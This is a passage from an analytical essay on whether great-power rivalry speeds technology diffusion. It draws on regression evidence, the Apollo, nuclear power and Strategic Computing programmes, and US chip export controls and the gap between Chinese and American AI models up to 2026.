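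Concentration and diffusion both change slowly, so 188 years of data provide fewer than 188 separate tests. In their *Online Appendix*, Milner and Solstad also ran the yearly regression with the previous year's diffusion as a control. The immediate coefficient on concentration falls from −0.35 to −0.07, with a standard error of 0.03. About 81% of a change in diffusion carries over into the next year, so a lasting fall in concentration would eventually have an effect of about 0.07/(1 − 0.81), or roughly 0.35, the same as before. However, the evidence for an effect of that size looks much less decisive than in the main table.

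Two series that drift over long periods can also appear related by chance or because they share a trend, such as the spread of democracy. An alternative measure of the balance of power counts the coalitions that great powers could form to control half of their combined resources. Its yearly effect disappears once democracy is included, while the share of power held by the top four states keeps about two thirds of its effect.

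Trade is another possible explanation. World trade collapsed with the First World War and didn't regain its 1913 level until the 1970s, as Comin and Mestieri point out, and power was also concentrated for much of this period. Countries that trade less have fewer chances to buy foreign machines or learn how others use them, so the collapse could have slowed the spread of technology. None of the controls that Milner and Solstad report measures trade directly. Rivalry could still account for part of the effect, since hostile states trade less, but it would then have slowed adoption.

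The mix of technologies also changes over time. New technologies usually grow fastest in percentage terms, so diffusion would look fast in any period with many of them. When Milner and Solstad leave out communication technologies, the coefficient in the main regression shrinks from −0.34 to −0.21. When they control for the pace of invention in the yearly tests, the effect is smaller but still significant.

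The power index includes iron and steel production and energy consumption, while the 20 technologies include two methods of making steel and the production of electricity. The index therefore partly measures the technology adoption it is used to explain. Milner and Solstad recalculated the index without steel and energy and found a slightly larger effect, which largely answers this objection. They got a similar result when they left each country out of the index used to explain its own adoption. However, the recalculated index still counts population, and no version includes chips, software or scientific skill, so China would score highly even if it had no AI industry.

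Concentration also measures how power is divided, and states with similar power can be friends. Milner and Solstad do show that low concentration is associated with more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending, and that technology spread faster when there was more such conflict. But the effect is small when they measure pressure on individual countries by changes in military spending by neighbours and great powers. By a rough calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase in this pressure is associated with at most a few tenths of a percentage point more growth in use a year, compared with 1.3 points for concentration. If fear of particular rivals were the main cause, this measure would probably show a larger effect, although military spending is a crude guide to what a government fears.

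Finally, the data cover the spread of existing technologies, while the claim about AI is often about invention. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the dates at which the 20 technologies were invented. This doesn't refute Taylor, whose argument concerns the threats facing particular countries, and 20 inventions are too few to settle much. But their main result, which is about adoption, can't support the claim that rivalry speeds up invention. They also warn that their theory may work less well for advanced technologies, such as the machines that make computer chips, because powerful states have more reason to keep these to themselves.

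Technology probably spread faster in periods when power was more evenly divided. It is much less clear how much of the difference was due to governments' fear of rivals.

### Two giants among ten states

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't simply predict that US–China competition will speed up the spread of AI, as an imaginary world of ten states shows.

| Division of power | Concentration |
|---|---|
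| One state has 50%, nine share the rest equally | 0.44 |
| One has 50%, a challenger has 20%, eight share the rest equally | 0.47 |
| Two have 25% each, eight share the rest equally | 0.25 |
| Two have 40% each, eight share the rest equally | 0.50 |

In the third case, for example, the two large states contribute 2 × 0.25², or 0.125, to the sum of squares. The other eight have 6.25% each and contribute about 0.031. Subtracting 1/10 from the total of 0.156 and dividing by 9/10 gives 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25.

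A challenger's rise can therefore lower concentration or raise it, depending on whether the challenger takes power from a larger state or from smaller ones. If it catches up at the leader's expense until both have 25%, concentration falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and the theory predicts faster diffusion. If the two then gain share from the other states until each has 40%, concentration rises to 0.50, higher than when there was a single dominant state, and the theory predicts slower diffusion. If the leader instead keeps its 50% and the challenger gains only from smaller states, concentration rises from the start.

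The effect of China's rise on the global concentration of power thus depends on whether China gained its share mostly from the US or from Europe, Japan and others. The effect of AI is equally uncertain. If only the two leading countries gain much power from AI, their rivalry could reduce the pressure on other countries to keep up. Milner and Solstad argue that when a few states are far ahead, the others have less reason to spend resources on catching up.

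That argument is mainly about the other states, and the two strongest might still put heavy pressure on each other to adopt technology. The index can't capture this, because it gives the same value to two equal powers whether they are enemies or allies. The mathematical link between the model and the index also assumes that states' strengths are spread evenly over a range, which poorly describes a world with two very strong states and many weak ones.

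The closest historical case in these data is the Cold War. Milner and Solstad estimate that technology use per head grew by 1.8 percentage points a year less during the Cold War than at other times with the same level of concentration. The comparison is crude, since those years differed from the rest of the two centuries in many other ways. But it suggests that technology didn't spread unusually fast around the world during this intense rivalry between two superpowers.

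## Apollo, civil nuclear power and the Strategic Computing programme

Foreign rivalry should be most likely to speed up technology when a government sets out to beat its rival. The United States did this with the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon, with civil nuclear power, and with Strategic Computing, a military research programme that paid for much of American AI research in the 1980s. The first two were responses to the Soviet Union, and the third was a response to Japan, an American ally. The government funded all three quickly, but only nuclear power later found many private buyers.

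### The race to the Moon

Two months after Sputnik, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. Congress created NASA in 1958, but President Eisenhower didn't commit the country to an all-out race, and NASA's 1959 plan put a crewed Moon landing some time after 1970. In April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade. In a recorded meeting in 1962, he told NASA's head that he had little interest in space for its own sake and wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

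NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9% of federal spending to 4.4%, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the programme's economic effects. The number of people working for NASA or its contractors grew from about 41,000 in 1960 to about 411,000 in 1965. Nine in ten of the 1965 workers were at private companies, because NASA preferred to buy its research and hardware from outside.

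Apollo is the clearest case of a rival speeding up a project. Nobody had a commercial reason to go to the Moon. Without the race against the Soviet Union, the July 1969 landing might have come a few years later, as NASA had planned, or several decades later, since Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for it. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since.

The US began its race to the Moon about three years before the Soviet leadership formally approved a crewed landing in August 1964. Soviet successes in orbit had given American officials reason to expect more, and the expectation of a rival was enough to start the programme.

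NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. It had fallen to 1.9% by 1970 and stayed at about 0.75% to 1% from 1975 until the end of the century. Some of this fall was inevitable, because NASA had already paid for most of the development work and launch sites by 1966. The Vietnam War and new social programmes also competed for the money. The cuts began before the Soviet Union gave up: NASA cancelled three landings in 1970, while Soviet engineers were still testing a Moon rocket. A Soviet landing would have mattered much less once the Americans had won the race.

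### What Apollo did for the economy

The economic effect of NASA's spending is hard to measure because NASA chose its contractors for their promise, so an industry that won contracts and then grew might have grown anyway. To address this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify the industries in each county that already had relevant skills when the space race began. They then compared the growth of these industries with that of others, before and after the race began. The data cover manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

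Industries with the skills NASA needed got more of its money, and their employment, capital and value added (output minus bought-in materials and services) grew by 35% to 50% relative to other industries. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Whalley says in an American Economic Association interview, *Technological spillovers* (2025), that firms hired more people and produced more without becoming more productive. The effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although those of a general-purpose technology would normally grow as firms learned to use it.

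Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about $0.30. Government spending in general usually raises it by $0.60 to $0.80, according to Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*. The 2023 working paper version of Kantor and Whalley (2025) had put NASA's figure at $1.60, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the method. But neither version found evidence of local productivity spillovers, and the 2025 journal article concludes that the programme had "only modest" economic effects.

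Comparing counties that had NASA contracts with counties that did not misses any gain the two groups share. For example, Apollo's orders helped make chips cheaper, which helped computer makers in both. Kantor and Whalley did model how workers, trade and production responded across regions and found little net effect, but they acknowledge that their estimates of technological spillovers are probably lower bounds. The estimates exclude NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, benefits abroad, and everything outside manufacturing.

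Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo reach a more favourable conclusion in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, using a method that can detect nationwide benefits. They use patent citations to trace how other industries drew on space technology, and find that it contributed to innovation and growth, especially in the 1960s and 1970s. Their growth estimates depend on a model in which space technology can benefit other industries, and a citation doesn't show that the later invention needed the earlier one. Both studies could be right if Apollo's technical benefits spread thinly over the whole country.

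Kantor thinks the Apollo programme sped up the development of existing ideas without adding much new knowledge. That is still acceleration, and it is what Kennedy wanted, but it had little effect on productivity in the rest of the economy.

### From submarines to power stations

Civil nuclear power began with a military reactor. In the late 1940s, the US Navy wanted a reactor small enough to drive a submarine, and a team under Captain Hyman Rickover chose a light-water design, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The navy tried liquid sodium as a coolant in its second, *Seawolf*, but soon replaced that reactor with a light-water one.

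Rivalry also drove the development of nuclear power on land. In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, Eisenhower used his Atoms for Peace speech to offer other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The offer was partly meant to win over allies and neutral countries before Moscow did. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a larger plant, Calder Hall, in 1956, mainly to make plutonium for weapons. Some members of Congress were worried enough to propose that the government build six power reactors. The Senate passed the bill in 1956, but the House narrowly rejected it.

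The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. Rickover's team had adapted its light-water reactor from one they were designing for an aircraft carrier, a project Eisenhower had cancelled. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency in charge of nuclear technology, owned the reactor. The local utility provided the site, the turbines and $5 million towards the reactor. Shippingport's electricity cost several times as much as electricity from coal, so no utility would have built the plant for profit.

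The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) says this policy was meant to provide cheap energy for American industry and to support American competitiveness in atomic technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accounted for about 20% of all federal research and development (R&D) spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, around 40% of the AEC's R&D spending went to developing power reactors, which works out to roughly 4% to 8% of all federal R&D spending.

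With the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress also limited how much a utility would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy estimates, with much uncertainty, that the resulting subsidy up to 2005 was worth at least as much as all the AEC's research on civilian reactors between 1954 and 1972. The subsidy was not in any research budget, and it may have mattered more to a utility's directors than the research did.

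### Did haste pick the wrong reactor?

In the 1950s, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate nuclear power, according to a later assessment in Nuclear Engineering International. Yet light-water reactors now make up more than four fifths of the world's total. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this to lock-in. When a technology gets better or cheaper as more people use it, an early lead can decide the market, even if a rival design would have been better in the long run. The US Navy's heavy investment gave light water that lead. Washington then subsidised light-water reactors at home and promoted them in Europe, partly because it wanted American plants running there soon. Other designs were hardly ready for sale by then.

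An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first gas-cooled plant costs 90, and each design gets 10% cheaper every time the number of plants built doubles. After 16 light-water plants, or four doublings, the next one costs about 66. A utility choosing between 66 and 90 picks light water. The gas-cooled design would reach 66 after only eight plants and be cheaper from then on, but somebody would have to pay for the first eight. A government hurried by rivalry has less time to build several designs and compare them.

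In practice, American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them. The early lead may instead have worked through other advantages, such as trained engineers, suppliers and regulators who knew the design.

It is also unclear whether light water was the worse design. Britain stayed with gas cooling into the 1960s, and its second generation of gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays; Dungeness B took about 18 years from order to first power. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Cowan could reply that both countries were comparing a design they had little experience with to one that had benefited from a decade of American funding. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, which shows that a determined government could avoid the lock-in. Rivalry probably helped decide which reactor the world uses, but it is unclear how much harm this did.

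### The build-out and the stall

Counts from the US Energy Information Administration show how slowly nuclear power grew after Shippingport and how quickly it grew later.

| Year | Operable US reactors | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1965 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 1970 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 1975 | 57 | 9% |
| 1980 | 71 | 11% |
| 1990 | 112 | 19% |
| 2000 | 104 | 20% |

The growth of nuclear power in the 1970s came from orders that utilities had placed since the mid-1960s, and those orders had little to do with the race with the Soviet Union. To create a market, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. The low prices persuaded utilities that nuclear power was competitive. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967 and about 40 in 1973 alone.

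US utilities ordered no reactors between 1979 and 2007, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 to 1978. About half of the roughly 250 reactors ever ordered in the US never opened. The table does not show the halt in orders, because plants ordered before 1974 kept opening until the 1990s.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the timing of the collapse in reactor orders better than the accident at Three Mile Island, which popular accounts often blame. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. After the oil shock of 1973, it grew by only 2% to 3% a year. Utilities found that they had ordered far too many power stations of all kinds, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. The accident, a partial reactor meltdown at a plant in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979, five years after orders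 began to collapse. It can't have caused the collapse, though it did make unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete.

Costs also rose. A court ruled in 1971 that the AEC had to review the environmental effects of new plants properly, and safety regulators kept adding requirements, some of them to plants already under construction. High interest rates in the late 1970s made every year of delay more expensive. Builders also started work on much larger reactors before they had experience with smaller ones. It is hard to divide the blame between regulation, interest rates and poor management, since each made the others worse.

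Fading fear of the Soviet Union explains very little of the stall. US–Soviet relations improved in the early 1970s, when reactor orders were at their highest. Relations deteriorated sharply from 1979 and military spending rose, but nobody ordered a reactor.

After the oil shock, the French government decided on a rapid nuclear programme because the country had little oil or coal of its own. The state-owned utility built more than 50 light-water reactors of a few standard types, and nuclear power supplied about three quarters of French electricity by 1990. Fear of depending on foreign oil, rather than a race with another nuclear power, drove the programme. France also had a single public buyer that could order dozens of plants regardless of what private investors thought of them.

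Rivalry therefore brought forward the first American nuclear power stations, probably by several years and perhaps by a decade. It had much less effect on how many the country eventually built, which depended on electricity demand, construction costs and who was buying.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The first four generations had used, in turn, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with many thousands of components. The fifth would run many processors at once and use formal logic to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The researchers hoped these machines would understand ordinary language and give expert advice.

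American newspapers reported planned budgets of up to $850 million, but the government eventually spent about $400 million. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, assembled a group of young researchers in Tokyo and deliberately kept the work open, publishing results and hosting foreign visitors.

Americans had already lost much of the market for cars, televisions and memory chips to Japanese companies, and many now expected to lose computers too. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned of this in their popular 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. In October that year, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (formerly ARPA, which had built ARPANET) announced Strategic Computing, with plans to spend $600 million over the first five years. In the standard history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the total at about $1 billion between 1983 and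 1993. Britain and the European Community began their own programmes around the same time.

Japan was an economic rival that the US was bound by treaty to defend, so a military programme was an odd response to Japanese competition. The plan mentioned that competition, but the products it described were for the armed forces to use in a war with the Soviet Union. Robert Kahn, the DARPA manager behind the plan, mainly wanted a large, steady increase in funding for computer research, and the Japanese project helped him and DARPA's director get the money from Congress. Technology companies have since used competition with China in a similar way, but Kahn and the director were public officials raising money for research they believed in.

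The programme had three goals that the public could understand:

- For the army, a vehicle that could drive itself across country.
- For the air force, a computer assistant that would advise a fighter pilot in combat.
- For the navy, a system that would help an admiral's staff plan and manage a battle.

DARPA expected these projects to create demand for better vision, speech and reasoning software, which would need faster computers. Advances in computers were then supposed to improve the software and, through it, the vehicle.

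Strategic Computing mostly missed its goals. In 1985, its autonomous vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking speed. It got faster over the next two years, but changing light and shadows confused its vision system, and DARPA wound the project down before the vehicle was useful to the army. Roland and Shiman argue that the programme failed to connect its parts. Teams built hardware and software on separate schedules, and a lab with a good new computer often had no program that anybody else needed. The timetable also assumed researchers would make scientific discoveries by set dates.

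Many of the programme's component technologies did advance. It funded computers with thousands of processors and better speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon University, which had received some of the vehicle funding, had a small neural network steering a van by 1989. None of this amounted to the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. It is also difficult to say how much the programme sped up these advances, because companies were investing in AI too. By one widely repeated estimate, they were spending about $1 billion a year by 1985, as much as Strategic Computing spent in a decade.

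AI funding fell at the end of the 1980s. Jacob Schwartz, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1987, had a low opinion of the AI work and cut it deeply. The commercial market weakened the same year, when ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the expensive special computers that AI companies sold. Customers had also found that expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, were costly to keep up to date. DARPA moved money into high-performance computing, and Strategic Computing had faded away as a separate programme by 1993.

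These cuts came while fear of Japan was near its height, just as Washington was preparing to fund Sematech, the chip consortium. The US government still wanted to compete with Japan but had decided that another technology was a better way to do it. American worries about Japan faded only in the 1990s, after its property and stock market bubble burst. By then the Fifth Generation project had ended. It had built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but companies had little use for them, and the Japanese government gave the software away.

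Rivalry raised spending on AI in this case, which is consistent with the argument from rivalry, but ten years of extra spending didn't produce what either government wanted. Both had backed reasoning by hand-written rules, which turned out to be a poor route to machine intelligence, and little was known about what would work better, however much they spent.

### Does military research produce more research?

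Two groups of economists have used data on many industries and places to test whether public money adds to private research or replaces it, which is hard to tell from case histories.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies US government research funding during the Second World War, a larger shock than Apollo. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb.

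Gross and Sampat grouped US patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from the wartime contracts, then tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with high and low shares had grown in parallel before the war but diverged afterwards. Doubling the share was associated with 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. Clusters with the most wartime research were producing 40% to 50% more patents than clusters with none.

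The most extreme case was Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratories were. Patents in computing and communications grew almost thirtyfold there during the war, fell back when it ended, and were ten times the pre-war level by the 1960s. Most of the later growth in the affected clusters came from inventors and firms without wartime contracts, including newcomers. Continued government funding helped this growth but wasn't necessary for it.

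The officials who placed the contracts could have picked places and technologies that were about to grow anyway. Gross and Sampat think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the officials cared about winning the war and gave little weight to what would sell afterwards. For example, they put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets would come too late. A more serious limitation is that the study measures the gap between clusters, which would widen if inventors moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, even if the country invented no more than before. Gross and Sampat do find that American patenting in the affected fields rose relative to foreign patenting after the war, so at least some of the gain was probably national.

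These results look much better than those for Apollo, though Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing output and productivity, which are harder to increase than patents. The type of work also differed. Wartime officials put academic physicists in charge of most of the big projects and built university laboratories to work on unsolved problems. NASA mostly bought engineering, and only 1.7% of the people working on its programmes in 1965 were at universities. Governments in a race may get more lasting benefits from funding research on open problems than from buying a finished machine.

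In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms to test whether companies cut their own research when the government pays for more. A simple comparison of public and private research could mislead, because governments may support industries that are already expanding or rescue ones that are shrinking. They therefore looked at changes in total defence research spending, which usually have political or military causes, and used each industry's usual share to predict how much it would get. When a government raises defence research spending because of a foreign threat, aircraft makers get a lot more and food companies hardly any more. If private research then rises more among aircraft makers, the public money is a likely cause.

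They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to about 5% more privately funded research in the same industry. Productivity also grew slightly faster. Companies in the same industry abroad did more research too, so one country's military research may speed up its rival's industries.

An average of this kind can't simply be applied to AI. Suppose the government pays for $20 million of an industry's research and companies pay for $80 million. If a 10% increase in government funding leads companies to spend 5% more, an extra $2 million of public money attracts $4 million from companies, which is believable. If the government pays for only $1 million and companies for $99 million, the same percentages imply that an extra $100,000 of public money attracts almost $5 million, which would be very surprising. The government's share of AI investment has been closer to the second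 case.

The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens credit government R&D outside defence with 20% to 25% of American productivity growth since the Second World War, as Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth* reports. Their total includes NASA, but also medical and basic research that had no particular connection to a foreign rival, so it is better evidence for the benefits of public research in general than for the benefits of races between countries.

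### When the state is the main customer

NASA could set the date of the landing because it decided what to build and paid for all of it. When Congress lost interest, the industry shrank because it had no other buyers for Moon rockets. DARPA hoped that the armed forces would buy what Strategic Computing produced. When they didn't, it was left with a collection of research projects. In both programmes, a change of mind in Washington was enough to slow the work.

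A change of mind in government would affect AI less than Apollo, because private companies pay for most of the data centres and sell to millions of customers. They would probably continue if the government stopped worrying about China. For the same reason, a worried government can add less than Kennedy could, at least in money. Nuclear power after 1963 is a closer comparison, because private utilities chose whether to buy reactors. Their orders rose and fell with cost and demand, and the government influenced them mostly through research it had already paid for and through liability and safety rules.

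These programmes are also a biased sample of technologies with a foreign rival, because all of them were funded and ran for years. Kennedy backed an American supersonic airliner in 1963 because Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was soon building one too. But Congress cancelled the American project in 1971, before a prototype had flown, because of its cost, its noise and doubts that airlines could make money with it. The US still didn't build one after both foreign aircraft went into service.

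## Chip controls, Chinese models and the pace of the frontier since 2022

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. Over the same period, the US government tightened its export controls on chips, and Chinese companies still released models only months behind American ones. The order of events fits the argument from rivalry poorly, even though the overall pattern seems to match it. The speedup began about nine months before DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed American investors with its R1 model in January 2025. American companies had also planned most of their next steps before R1 came out.

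### How the chip controls work

In October 2022, the US began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, says the aim is to stop China from buying or making advanced chips that would give its armed forces an advantage.

Training a model and using it put different demands on chips. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so the connections between chips matter as well as the speed of each chip. When a chatbot answers a question, its chips reread the model's parameters from memory for every few letters they produce, so fast memory often matters more than fast calculation.

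The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and data exchange. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of its best chip, the H100, that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used H800s for R1 and the model it was built on, V3. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, the calculating power per unit of chip area. This change ended sales of the H800 in China.

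Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's calculating power but very fast memory, which made it poor for training large models but good for running them. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and to more chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own equivalent of the H20. In April 2025, Washington required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). A few months later, the government let H20 sales resume.

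The distinction between chips for training AI models and chips for running them has since become less clear. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, learn partly by generating huge numbers of trial answers, so chips that run these models well are also useful for training them.

### Sales, refusals and rented chips

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more and faster memory than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped limited sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips. The conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), included testing in the US, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers for use in the US.

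By then Beijing was less keen for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips. By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s, but they held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since every H200 had to pass through the US. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. That is roughly 290 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. On 17 November, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped these shipments.

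Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. From 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighbouring countries bought chips that Chinese firms could not buy, and sold those firms computing time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that such a service fell outside the controls. BIS now says the service has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

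A rule issued in November 2026 addresses rental by requiring a licence for advanced chips if the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with an exception for American companies that report on their use.

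By a rough calculation, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips from one provider under the limit to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but it couldn't compete at the frontier that way. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take 750 of those chips about five months. Epoch AI estimates, very tentatively, that GPT-5 needed about 19 times as much computing as V3, which would take the same 750 chips about eight years.

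### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers say the chip controls have hindered them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its being trained with less computing power than the leading closed models.

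Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support the same conclusion. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, was China's strongest model at the time and took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model released nine months earlier, took about eight times as many. Chinese companies would presumably have trained larger models if they could have bought chips as freely as American companies did.

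It is harder to say how much of the shortage was due to the controls. Chinese companies could still rent computing power, use stockpiled chips or buy smuggled ones, so until late 2026 the controls made computing more expensive without cutting it off. By 2026 the Chinese government was also keeping out chips that the US was willing to sell. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government seems to have accepted slower progress for now to depend less on the US later, which is also an effect of the rivalry.

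The controls may have sped up American AI slightly. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that total revenue wouldn't fall because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, the chips that China can't use will go to other buyers, many of them American.

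### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. It measures the lag on a given day as the time since the leading US model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

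The table below applies that rule to the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 for six models, each of which was China's best when it came out.

| Chinese model | Release | Points behind the best US model | First US model that was clearly better | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 3.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
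| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

All but the first of these lags are shorter than the seven-month average in Epoch AI's study, partly because they are measured on the day the Chinese model was released. Each lag then grows until the next strong Chinese model appears. Counting from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, rather than from the full release, makes R1's lag four months instead of one. Kimi K3's lag could be anywhere from three to five months, because its true score could plausibly be about two and a half points higher or lower than measured.

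Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the gap between them has averaged four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Neither estimate compares China with the US. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed, and American companies have also released open-weight models.

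Epoch AI also puts the gap between open and closed models at eight points. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take about seven months, not four. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether one counts back to the last frontier model of equal strength or converts the score gap into time.

Percentage gaps are even less informative, because a small difference in score can reflect a long delay if the last few points are the hardest to gain. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Companies also choose which tests to publish. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026), but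 it scores almost four points lower on Epoch AI's index.

These figures don't show what effect the controls had. China was already behind before 2022, and with free access to chips it might have caught up by now. The lag hasn't widened steadily as the rules have tightened, but chips bought before a rule can stay in use for years, which may delay its effect. Copying may also help keep the lag short, since a developer that can learn from the leader's models may stay only a few months behind even with far fewer chips. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data.

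### Efficiency, open weights and domestic chips

The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to get around the H800's slow connections and designed V3 so that only a small part of the model is active at a time. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted more than others towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little computing power.

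Jin and colleagues also tracked how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied projects related to language models to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around export controls on chips. Jin and colleagues interpret this as Chinese developers turning to software they can run and change without foreign permission.

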